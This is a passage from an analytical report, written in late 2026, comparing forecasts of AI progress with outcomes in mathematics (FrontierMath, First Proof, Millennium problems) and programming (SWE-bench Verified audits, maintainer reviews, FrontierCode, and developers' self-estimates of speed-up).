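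Scoring forecasts before their deadline makes forecasters look too cautious. A record score can't go down, so by October 2026 a forecast for December could already have proved too low but not yet too high. Counting only the forecasts that had already failed would therefore exaggerate how often people underestimate AI. This bias can't explain a FrontierMath forecast that AI beat by four years, but it is a reason to wait until the deadline before counting near misses.

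### Cotra's ten tasks

Cotra predicted tasks instead of scores. In mid-January 2026 she chose five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she put at about 20%. She published them on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), which also has her assessment as of 13 August.

| Area | Task at 80% | Status | Task at 20% | Status |
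|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | *Pokémon*, as well as a ten-year-old | Done | *Slay the Spire 2*, as well as a top player | Not done |
| Logistics | A child's birthday party | Unclear | A wedding with 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | A coherent four-minute film | Close | A ten-minute film of festival standard | Not done |
| Making games | A passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | An excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
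| Mathematics | The hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done | A paper for a top journal | Arguably done |

If her probabilities were right, about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones should be done by December. By August, three of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones were done, counting the doubtful cases as the table does. Her Brier score was then 0.22, only slightly better than answering 50% to everything. If the party and the four-minute film also succeed by December and nothing else changes, her score will be 0.10, which is good.

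Cotra thinks AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Ten tasks are too few to confirm that, and several of her verdicts depend on interpretation. For the mathematics paper, AI had produced proofs that she considered good enough, but readers objected that it could not explain them well enough to write the paper by itself. Nobody had documented an AI planning a child's party, although AI seemed capable of every part of the job. She suspects that setting up the AI might take more effort and money than anyone wants to spend on a party.

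Her numerical forecasts are easier to check. In January the longest 50% time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes. She expected it to reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with an 80% chance of more than 15 hours. By early March she thought her forecast was much too low. METR's measurements in November went up to 27 hours, so the 24-hour forecast was only slightly low.

### Why some forecasts came close

Since several groups forecast FrontierMath, it allows the fairest comparison between them.

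| Who | When | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest respondents before o3 | December 2024 | Under 24% by end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| All AI Digest respondents | Winter 2024–25 | 40% by end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| LEAP experts | Summer 2025 | 75% by end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | August 2025 | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Cotra | January 2026 | About 80% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |

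Cotra based her FrontierMath forecast on the trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index. She expected the index to rise from 154 to 169, about its recent pace, and calculated that a model at 169 would score about 85% on FrontierMath. She then subtracted a few points because she thought progress would slow near the top. Her forecast would have been slightly more accurate without that subtraction. Todd says his forecasts improved after he stopped, at the end of 2025, choosing values midway between the old trend and the new one.

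An accurate starting score seems to matter at least as much as the forecasting method. The superforecasters of 2022 who had not taken Minerva's results into account, the people who answered AI Digest's survey before o3 was announced, and those who believed the top Cybench score was 35% all started too low. Survey organizers can easily fix part of this by giving respondents the latest score on the day the survey opens and updating it if a new model comes out.

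Forecasting errors tend to grow the further ahead a forecast extends. A forecaster who assumes half the true pace of progress will be half a year behind after one year and two and a half years behind after five. That alone would make AI Digest's one-year questions easier than LEAP's question about 2030. Short-range forecasts can still be badly wrong. The 2021 MATH forecast covered less than a year, and Todd's forecast for FrontierMath was already too low after about four months.

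Self-selection is the hardest explanation to test. Readers of an AI newsletter probably knew the recent scores better than economists on the LEAP panel did. But Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the forecasts of economists, computer scientists and people in the industry. Experts who work on AI every day should have known the scores, and as a group they did not expect noticeably faster progress. Spending more time on the questions was not enough either. Superforecasters on the panel spent a median of 90 minutes per survey, twice as long as the experts.

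We can only guess at the causes, because none of these comparisons is an experiment. Nobody gave the same people the same question with and without a trend line, or randomly assigned them an old or a new starting score.

### From scores to skills

Even a perfect forecast of scores on RE-Bench, which METR built to track the automation of AI research, wouldn't show how much research AI can do. AI Digest's respondents were almost exactly right about RE-Bench, but Epoch AI points out that the benchmark's problems are tidy and give quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves many tasks at once and millions of lines of code.

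The same respondents were much less accurate about what AI would do outside the tests. Their median forecast for combined annualised revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure explains part of the gap, but Epoch AI calculated that the growth most of them expected would have produced at most about $19 billion even from the correct figure. They also expected OpenAI's rating of its models' biological and chemical risk to stay the same, but it rose.

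LEAP's panellists disagreed about what benchmark scores imply for research ability, so two of them could give the same FrontierMath forecast and still disagree completely about research. When the Institute asked them in 2025 whether AI would help solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, many of those who thought it likely cited Olympiad medals and rising FrontierMath scores. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) records that others replied that Olympiad problems can be solved with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career.

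Predicting which tasks AI will be able to do, as Cotra did, is closer to predicting research skill than predicting benchmark scores is. But she warns that she chose her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks tend to be easier for AI. A prediction about making a film can specify the film's length and the prompt, but it is much harder to turn "finds good research questions" into a prediction that anyone can score.

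*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent forecasting tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, on the grounds that nobody can build a record of accuracy on general intelligence that doesn't exist yet. These tournaments would show who is good at short-term forecasts, but in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about the risks humanity faces by 2100. A good record of predicting next year's scores may therefore not show whose long-term forecasts to trust.

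## Mathematics: predictions, scores and solved problems

In November 2024 the best AI systems could solve almost none of the problems in a new and very hard mathematics test. Two years later, AI had solved two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In between, Epoch AI tracked the test scores, mathematicians judged the models' work as it appeared, and several groups forecast when AI would solve a famous problem. We can therefore check what each kind of evidence suggested at the time.

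### FrontierMath in November 2024

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath when leading models already solved over 90% of the problems in older tests such as MATH. More than 60 mathematicians wrote several hundred problems for it, in subjects from number theory to category theory, and kept them unpublished so that models could not have seen the answers. A typical problem takes a specialist hours, and some take days.

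Every problem in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* has an answer that a program can check, such as a whole number, a matrix or a formula. Reviewers looked for shortcuts and tried to keep the chance of a lucky guess below 1%. Under the rules, a model may run Python code and use up to a million tokens per problem. It then submits a short program that returns the answer, and gets one point if the answer is right. Nobody grades the reasoning, so a model that correctly infers the answer from a pattern in its calculations gets the same score as one that proves it.

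Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to ones that would suit an advanced graduate student. Tier 4, added later, consists of research-level problems.

When Epoch AI launched the benchmark, it tested six leading models, and none solved more than 2% of the problems. Fields medalists Terence Tao and Timothy Gowers looked at some of the hardest problems. Gowers had no idea how to solve the ones he saw. Tao thought that, in the near term, the only way to solve them without an expert in the area was for a semi-expert, such as a graduate student, to work with AI and algebra software. In the paper that introduced the benchmark, he guessed that the problems would remain too hard for AI for at least several years.

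Around the same time, Epoch AI asked several mathematicians when AI would be able to do research. Richard Borcherds, another Fields medallist, guessed that it would overtake people in about ten years, with a lot of uncertainty. He discounted colleagues' view that AI would never really understand mathematics, because strong chess players had once told him the same about chess computers. Tao thought it very unlikely that AI would do research unassisted within three or four years. Borcherds thought AI was "pretty close" to a narrower skill, translating a great deal of human mathematics into a form that computers can check, and by 2026 it was doing so on a large scale.

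OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the benchmark's problems and can see most of their solutions, which led to concern that this access could raise its models' scores. Epoch AI withheld some solutions to check whether it did. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that, over two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could not see (25%) and three of the 28 that it could (11%). The sample is small, but it provides no evidence that OpenAI's access raised its scores.

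### Forecasts about the Millennium problems

In December 2024, a month after the launch, 1,580 AI researchers who had published at leading AI venues answered a survey by AI Impacts, a research project that has run such surveys since 2016 (*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). According to Todd, their median estimate was that AI would solve an outstanding problem, such as a Millennium problem, in about 2054, but it did so after 21 months.

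The experts on the LEAP panel were more optimistic in 2025. Their median forecasts gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium problem by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. AI has now done this, so the experts' forecasts have Brier scores of 0.81 for 2027, 0.64 for 2030 and 0.16 for 2040. Only the 2040 forecast scored better than a 50% forecast would have.

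The experts disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. The most optimistic quarter gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, while the least optimistic quarter gave 10% or less. Some experts' forecasts were therefore much more accurate than the median, although nobody could have known in 2025 whose forecasts to trust.

Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027, which was below the LEAP median, although his benchmark forecasts were higher than most. He blames two mistakes. He did not expect FrontierMath scores to rise so fast, and he thought there might be a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having genuinely new insights. He credits only a few people with predicting the progress, including Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

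Forecasts still hadn't caught up by the summer of 2026. In June, the 17 forecasters on a Metaculus (2024) question gave a median date of December 2035 and a 26.5% chance before 2030. The question is stricter than LEAP's because the AI has to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal has to publish the proof. These requirements might reasonably lead a forecaster who expected a proof in 2026 to answer 2028 or 2029, but they can hardly explain a median of 2035.

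### 2025: a bet, a warning and a contest

Early in 2025, people had good reason to distrust FrontierMath. OpenAI's model o3-mini scored up to 32% on it but solved none of the problems from a recent olympiad. Olympiad problems require a complete proof, and graders take off marks for every gap, whereas FrontierMath problems require only the right answer. FrontierMath therefore did not measure the ability to write proofs.

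It was a poor guide to how long that weakness would last. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that in July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 out of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language under the contest's time limits, and former medallists graded them. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think got the same score, which was officially certified.

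In March 2025, between the warning and the gold medal, Litt made his bet with Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI who helped write the FrontierMath announcement. Besiroglu wins if, by 2030, AI can autonomously produce papers as good as the best few published in 2025, at a cost comparable to that of human experts. Litt gave odds of three to one and will judge the outcome.

Litt judges the bet although he is a party to it. Deciding whether a paper is among the year's best takes a person with taste, because no program can do it. The forecast will therefore be settled by his later appraisal, and his standards could shift without anyone noticing, a danger of hindsight that he has pointed out himself.

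In February 2026 Litt said he expected to lose the bet because the models had improved faster than he had anticipated. He later remarked that their best work covers only a small sliver of mathematics, which suggests another reason for his poor odds. A few excellent papers in whatever fields suit the models would be enough for him to lose, even if AI could not do everything mathematicians do.

Also in 2025, Epoch AI tested how well people do on FrontierMath. It brought about forty people to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a mix of outstanding undergraduates and specialists with graduate training. They worked in eight teams for four and a half hours on 23 problems, with internet access but no AI. The average team solved 19%, while OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%, or five problems. Each problem that o4-mini solved was also solved by at least one team. If a problem counts as solved when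 any team solved it, the human score rises to 35%.

Neither human score, 19% or 35%, is quite a fair comparison with the AI's. No team had specialists in all four advanced subjects, so 19% is probably too low for a team that did. But the 35% figure is based on eight human attempts at each problem and only one by the AI. The contest also had a higher proportion of hard problems than the full benchmark. When Epoch AI reweighted the results to match the full benchmark, the human scores rose to about 30% and 52%. The same adjustment gave o4-mini 37%, nearly double the 19% it actually scored on the full benchmark, so the reweighting is not reliable.

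Epoch AI settled on a human baseline of 30% to 50%, and thought AI would probably be unambiguously above it by the end of 2025. The best score at the end of the year was 40.7%, in the middle of that range. The forecast was slightly too optimistic, which is rare among forecasts in this field.

In July 2025, research-level problems still seemed too hard for AI. The best score on FrontierMath's Tier 4 was 6.3%, and most leading models scored zero (Wolf, 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*). GPT-5 Pro later scored 13% in a single run.

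### The first half of 2026

In January 2026, Epoch AI wrote that AI would probably soon solve problems that no human had solved. GPT-5.2 Pro was already producing proofs of Erdős problems. Mathematicians generally considered these problems easy, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* gives examples. Problem 397 turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese team-selection test. Problem 728 was open, but it was minor and was solved with known methods.

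Tao's opinion of the models was rising too. In September 2024 he had compared working with an OpenAI model to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student". Nicholson (2026) reported in *Terence Tao*, written for OpenAI's own forum, that by March 2026 Tao called current models "ready for primetime" in mathematics and theoretical physics. In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Erdős had posed in 1946, a problem much harder to dismiss as easy.

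That month, an AI-assisted review of FrontierMath flagged fatal errors in about a third of all the problems. At the benchmark's launch, second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about one problem in 20. After people checked the flags, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the benchmark.

The 40.7% score at the end of 2025 came from a test in which about 42% of the problems were faulty. In the extreme case where models could get no credit on any faulty problem, they solved 40.7 of every 58 sound ones, or about 70%. The true figure is probably lower, because a model can sometimes get the point despite an error in the problem. Still, anyone who thought at the end of 2025 that AI failed at most of FrontierMath may have been wrong about the sound problems.

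The repairs also make the rise in 2026 look steeper than it was. A rise from 40.7% to 94% is 3.1 units of log-odds, while a rise from 70% to 94% is 1.9, so in the extreme case about two-fifths of the apparent progress came from fixing the test.

### First Proof

A group of mathematicians started First Proof to test AI on real research without waiting for it to solve an open problem. According to *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026), mathematicians submit statements from their own work in progress, each with an unpublished proof and a comment on how hard it seemed. The organisers choose some of them, and every AI system gets one attempt at each. Because the proofs exist but are unpublished, a failure can't mean that the problem was impossible, and a model can't look up the answer.

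Experts then read the AI's proofs, as referees do for a journal. In the second batch of ten problems, the best model got six or seven right, according to *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, June 2026). *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), the text of a public lecture, reports that for seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a solution that a referee considered essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. Computing for each problem cost tens to hundreds of dollars.

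First Proof (2026) ran its third batch in October, on problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages. Five systems had 24 hours each and no human help. Thirty reviewers met for two days to grade the solutions without knowing which system had written them. Wrong answers now cost points, which gave systems a reason to leave a problem blank when stuck.

| System | Second batch | Third batch | Cost of third batch |
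|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 | $1,888 |
| OpenAI's model alone | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 | $36 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | Not tested | 0 of 10 | About $2,000 |

ProofCouncil is software built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so the first two rows compare ways of using much the same system. ProofCouncil solved two more problems at about fifty times the cost. A mathematician who tries a model once in a browser may therefore report less skill than the same model shows with more computing power.

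The reviewers also graded the systems' writing and citations, which a program that checks final answers would not assess. They found adequate citations in only four of Astra's ten solutions, and even ProofCouncil's explanations got negative average scores on a third of its answers.

First Proof probably resembles research more closely than FrontierMath does, but it is a poor basis for judging a trend because its two batches contained different problems. An easier selection in October could explain a gain of two problems out of ten. *AI and humanity's long conversation* describes First Proof as the most comprehensive picture available to research mathematicians, but too new to extrapolate from.

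It also leaves out the choice of problem. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician on the First Proof team, told The Washington Post that scientists have to work out which directions will be fruitful. She gave the example of a geologist asking for the average colour of a rock on Earth, which is a real question but probably not an interesting one.

### August to November 2026

On 10 August Anthropic published Claude's attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The attempt failed but improved a related bound. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". The article was right that Claude had not proved the hypothesis and that the related result was a major advance. Alpöge released the full proof 102 days later.

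The first Millennium problem was solved in September. It concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water and air move. The problem is whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth or can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down. An outside force may push on the fluid, but according to Quanta Magazine, the prize version requires that force to be smooth too, so that an irregular force can't cause the breakdown. People had already made progress on related questions. In 2013, for example, Thomas Hou and Guo Luo used computer models to simulate a singularity in a simpler set of equations, for a fluid inside a cylinder.

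OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved the equations can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* noted that only one Millennium problem had been solved before. It also reported rumours among mathematicians about the proof's origin, and OpenAI denied all the allegations. The dispute matters less for LEAP's forecast, which counts substantial AI help, than for forecasts about AI working independently. On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, announced a stronger result on the same problem.

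FrontierMath became saturated in the same month as the Navier–Stokes result, with a best overall score of 94%. On 12 September, the Chinese outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last remaining Tier 4 problem and that Epoch AI now considered the tier saturated. By then AI had solved every problem in the tier at least once, whereas the best score fourteen months earlier had been 6.3%.

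In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, then withdrew three the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, October, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). That is a very low error rate, but a day is too short for people to read so much mathematics. About 45% of the papers came with proofs written in Lean, which a computer can check. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, describes downloading all the Lean proofs and confirming that they were internally consistent, without understanding any of them. Specialists will probably find more errors as they read the other 400 or so papers.

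The proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, was one more warning before the Riemann hypothesis itself was solved. The zeta function has infinitely many zeros in a vertical strip of the complex plane between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis says they all lie on the line at one half. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis says only that a strip of some fixed width next to the right-hand edge contains no zeros. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that AI had proved it and that human experts had unpacked the proof. One mathematician called the implications "staggering".

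Alpöge's proof of the full hypothesis followed on 20 November. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper in English. Williams thinks that is probably more Lean than people have ever written. Alpöge credits the model with much of the work and wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is correct, but no human has read it through, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

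### How much warning the FrontierMath curve gave

At the end of 2025, the log-odds projection for FrontierMath was for a rise from 40.7% to between 55% and 91% by September 2026. The Navier–Stokes proof was then about nine months away and the Riemann proof nearly eleven. So the projection showed, most of a year in advance, that something large was happening in AI mathematics. Epoch AI reached roughly that conclusion in January.

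But the curve didn't show when any particular open problem would be solved. Even a forecaster who knew in advance that the score would be 94% in September would have had to guess what a system with that score could do on an unsolved problem. Someone who waited for FrontierMath to saturate before taking seriously the idea that AI could solve Millennium problems would have had no warning of the Navier–Stokes proof and about two months' warning of the Riemann proof.

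How well AI did in the autumn of 2026 depended heavily on whether anybody already knew the answer.

| Test | Did someone know the answer? | What the AI had to produce | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Yes | An answer | 94% |
| First Proof, third batch | Yes | A full proof | 9 of 10 |
| FrontierMath: Open Problems | No | A checkable construction | 10 of 49 |
| OpenAI's October release | No | A solution or partial progress | About 9% of 4,000 |
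| FrontierMath Erdős | No | A proof in Lean | 2 of 68 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, since the budgets and systems differ and some of the open problems may have no solution. But budgets alone can't explain such a large drop. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a paper on mathematical discovery with AI, concludes that AI can solve a generic research problem 90% of the time if the problem is well defined. That figure is about right for problems whose answer somebody already knows, but far too high for open ones, as the paper's own count for FrontierMath: Open Problems shows.

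AI alone solved five of those ten problems. People working with AI solved the other five, including the only one in the "major advance" tier and the only one in the "breakthrough" tier. So AI working alone had solved none of the nine most important problems on Epoch AI's list at about the time OpenAI's internal model solved Navier–Stokes. A benchmark made of real open problems gave little more warning of the most famous results than FrontierMath did.

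Todd was therefore right to suspect a large gap between solving problems with known answers and finding new insights. His forecast still failed because AI didn't need a high success rate. A 9% success rate gave OpenAI's model hundreds of results. Famous problems are presumably harder than the average problem on such a list, but they also attract the best models and the largest budgets. A forecaster could have correctly expected AI to solve open problems rarely and still have been badly surprised by the list of problems it solved.

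Counting papers overstates AI's success rate, because people seldom write a paper about an AI that got nowhere. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) found 717 mentions of named open problems in papers that made substantial use of AI. Only 103 of those problems were still open, and another 93 were partly solved. Some of the problems were also new. Of the 329 with a stated date, 36 were from 2026 itself, so nobody had had long to try them.

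### Appraisals and forecasts compared

Specialists' record over these two years mostly supports the idea that they are better at judging finished work than at predicting it. Mathematicians said in early 2025 that models were weak at proofs, in January 2026 that the Erdős results came from easy problems, and in June that the best systems could prove most but not all of a set of new research statements. These judgments all fit the evidence at the time. Nearly all the forecasts from the same period predicted slower progress than occurred, including Tao's estimate of several years for FrontierMath and the AI researchers' estimate of 2054.

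The comparison somewhat favours appraisals, because nobody scores them as strictly as forecasts. A remark such as "a mediocre graduate student" has no resolution date or agreed test, so it can hardly turn out to be false the way a 7% forecast can. First Proof's grades are better evidence, because the reviewers had to give a verdict on each proof.

FrontierMath's errors are the main evidence against trusting specialists' judgment. Professional mathematicians wrote the problems and other mathematicians reviewed them, yet 42% needed correction or removal. Mathematicians ought to be good at judging whether an answer is correct, but many of those involved missed mistakes that an AI-assisted review later flagged. They may have taken less care over a test question than over a theorem they meant to publish. Either way, an expert's approval of a problem was weaker evidence that it was correct than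 it seemed in 2024.

There is less agreement about what the new proofs are worth. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to be something people can share, follow and learn from, and that Alpöge's Lean code is not. Tao also wants mathematicians to care less about who proves a result first and more about digesting it, which includes finding its "right proof", but he can hold that view and still accept the first proof as a proof. By the ordinary standard, the Riemann hypothesis is now a theorem, so any forecast of when AI would prove it can be checked. Very few forecasters were also asked when anyone would understand such a proof.

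People most easily misread an appraisal by treating it as a forecast. "No closer than a week ago" described progress on the Riemann hypothesis as of August, but many readers would have taken it to mean that a proof was far off. Tao's statement that AI would not do research unassisted by 2028 is harder to judge, because the systems in First Proof proved most of what they tried without human help. Whether he was wrong depends on whether research includes choosing the problem, which people still did in both First Proof and OpenAI's release.

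### P versus NP

With P versus NP, another Millennium problem, we can see experts disagree before the outcome is known. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly. For instance, a filled-in sudoku is easy to check, but large versions of the puzzle seem very hard to solve. Nearly all specialists believe that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it.

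In a blog post of 25 November 2026, after a run of AI results in the field, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that for the first time he had a gut feeling that a proof that P and NP are different "is not far". Lance Fortnow, another specialist in the subject, responded to the same events in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (December 2026) and stood by an old prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine." He also believes that P and NP are different, but sees no good approach to proving it.

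Both men know the subject about as well as anyone, so their disagreement is hardly about the existing mathematics. Fortnow's reason is the lack of an approach, which would have been a good reason at any time in the past fifty years but is weaker if AI can find approaches that people have missed. Aaronson's reason is the recent pace of results, a kind of evidence that most forecasters underrated between 2024 and 2026. But recent progress can also mislead, as it did when Weil's success in the 1940s made mathematicians hopeful about the Riemann hypothesis.

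Neither prediction has a date that would allow it to be scored soon. "Not far" could mean two years or fifteen, and Fortnow may live a long time. Probabilities of a proof by the end of 2030 would be more useful. If one forecaster said 60% and another 5%, a proof by then would give them Brier scores of 0.16 and 0.90, and no proof would give them 0.36 and 0.0025. If the proof were written in Lean, a computer could check it within about a day, which would settle whose forecast was closer.

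## Programming: test scores against the verdicts of maintainers and developers

In programming, the same piece of AI work can be run through automated tests and reviewed by a maintainer, who reads the code and decides whether to accept it into the software project or send it back. Researchers have also timed programmers who had estimated how much AI speeds them up, so those estimates can be checked against measured times.

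### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

A SWE-bench Verified score is only as good as the hidden tests that each code change has to pass. OpenAI checked these tests when it prepared the benchmark in 2024. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems from an older version, and OpenAI kept 500.

Many bad tests got through anyway. In the audit that led OpenAI to drop the benchmark in February 2026, at least six engineers examined each of the 138 problems that its model o3 often failed. About 49 had tests that accepted only one way of writing the fix. Another 26 or so had tests for behavior that the problem description didn't mention. One description mentions a single bug in a mathematics library, but the human programmer had fixed three and the tests check all of them, so models often fixed the described bug and still failed.

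Epoch AI had estimated a much lower error rate than OpenAI's audit implies, partly because maintainers had merged all the original fixes. A merged fix is good evidence that the human solution works, but it doesn't show that the tests would accept other solutions that work equally well. Programmers write a project's tests to check one particular change, as OpenAI pointed out in a later audit.

Bad tests lower a model's score, but scores can also be too high because the model has memorized answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI's engineers had judged almost impossible. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three other models for memorized material, with up to 15 turns per problem. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a problem's description and the exact fix, including the line numbers, when given only the problem's identification number. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a code comment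 word for word.

Those 31 problems added 6.2 percentage points to GPT-5.2's score, slightly more than the record had risen over the previous half-year. GPT-5.2 may have solved some of them by guessing correctly what the tests required, so memory needn't account for all 6.2 points. But a forecaster extending the trend in early 2026 could not have told whether the last six points came from better programming or better recall.

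OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but later audited it and found that about 30% of its tasks were broken too.

### What maintainers thought of code that passed

A test can also pass code that maintainers would reject. METR looked for this error in a study published in March 2026. Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. All but 31 of the changes had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written the code. They accepted each change or asked for revisions, and gave their main reason.

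They would have refused roughly half of the changes that had passed.

Maintainers can be fussy or inconsistent, so METR mixed in 47 of the original human fixes, all of which had gone into the projects years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, or 32 of the 47. METR took that as the best result anyone could expect and adjusted the AI models' results accordingly:

adjusted merge rate = (share of problems with an acceptable change) / 0.68

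The merge rate averaged 24 points below the test score after the adjustment and 35 points below it without the adjustment. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the problems and that maintainers would have merged their code on about 23%, or about 33% after the adjustment.

The 68% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes. A rough 95% interval runs from 55% to 81%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. Across that interval, the gap would range from about 16 points to about 30. The maintainers' standard was clearly stricter than the tests, but the exact difference is too uncertain to rely on.

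Maintainers turned down a third of the human-written code that their own projects had once accepted. But they also rated about 85% of these fixes as at least four-fifths of the way to being acceptable, so most of their inconsistency was over small remaining improvements. The rejections are therefore weaker evidence against expert appraisal than they may seem.

Their reasons for refusing AI code were more varied. Some changes were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or didn't solve the problem, even though every test had passed. Newer Claude models produced fewer of the serious faults, and most of the improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was in code quality.

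METR did not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer normally gets comments from the maintainer and tries again. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. But the maintainers waived their usual requirement that changes include tests, which favoured the models.

The 31 changes that had failed the tests served as a check for the opposite error, in which tests reject code that a maintainer would have merged. They covered 27 problems, and the error occurred on only one. This result and OpenAI's audit do not necessarily conflict, because OpenAI deliberately examined problems that a strong model kept failing, where broken tests should be most common.

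A constant gap between test scores and merge rates does not change the growth rate, so it is less of a problem for extrapolating test scores than a growing gap would be. METR found only weak evidence that the gap is growing. The merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, which is too uncertain to be evidence either way.

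### A benchmark with the maintainer's standard built in

If tests miss what maintainers care about, one remedy is to ask maintainers for their requirements first and build them into the benchmark. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Introducing FrontierCode*, from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. They treated correctness as the minimum and also asked whether the maintainer would merge the code.

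Maintainers of each project write FrontierCode's grading criteria in advance. A change that fails any "blocking" criterion scores zero, and any other change scores the weighted total of the criteria it meets. For the second version, more than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task, according to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026).

FrontierCode's instructions are deliberately incomplete. The model gets the sort of informal request that a colleague might make, and has to work out the rest from the existing code. If the request mentions a bug in one place and a neighbouring function has the same bug, a thorough programmer fixes both. Most coding benchmarks specify the task in full. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0, for instance, is to produce a faster version of a graph library, and the instructions specify which features to leave out and how the hidden tests will measure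 speed.

The stricter version spreads the models out much more than FrontierCode 1.1 did.

| Version | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Grok 4.7 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 54.6% | 53.3% | 47.6% | 44.2% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 45.5% | 42.8% | 28.6% | 17.7% |

Kimi K3 was about 10 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on the old version and is 28 points behind on the new one. Both versions rank these four models in the same order, but they give very different estimates of how far behind the weaker models are.

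The best result rose to 49.1% in November 2026, when Anthropic published scores for its new model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. A change that clears every blocking criterion can still lose points on the others, so the score doesn't mean that maintainers would merge about half of the model's code. If all tasks count equally, at least 49.1% of its changes must have cleared every blocking criterion, and the true share is probably higher.

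The benchmark's standard is also higher than the one maintainers usually apply. In 80% of the tasks, its reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and Cognition's reviewers frequently found overlooked cases in the merged versions. One of Cognition's AI agents found a security hole in code that a project was already using. A human score on the same tasks would make the 49.1% score much easier to interpret, since human-written code scored only 68% in METR's study.

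### How fast developers thought they were

Asking developers how much AI helps them takes far less effort than having maintainers review their code. METR tested how accurate developers' answers are in a randomised trial in the first half of 2025. The models it used and its measurement of AI's effect on speed are long out of date, but the trial is still the clearest test of self-estimates.

In the study, sixteen experienced developers worked on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, each typically about two hours long. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the Claude models of the time.

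The developers predicted how much time AI would save them and afterwards estimated how much it had saved. METR also asked economists and machine-learning researchers for forecasts.

| Source | Change in time per job with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning researchers' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
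| Measured | 19% more |

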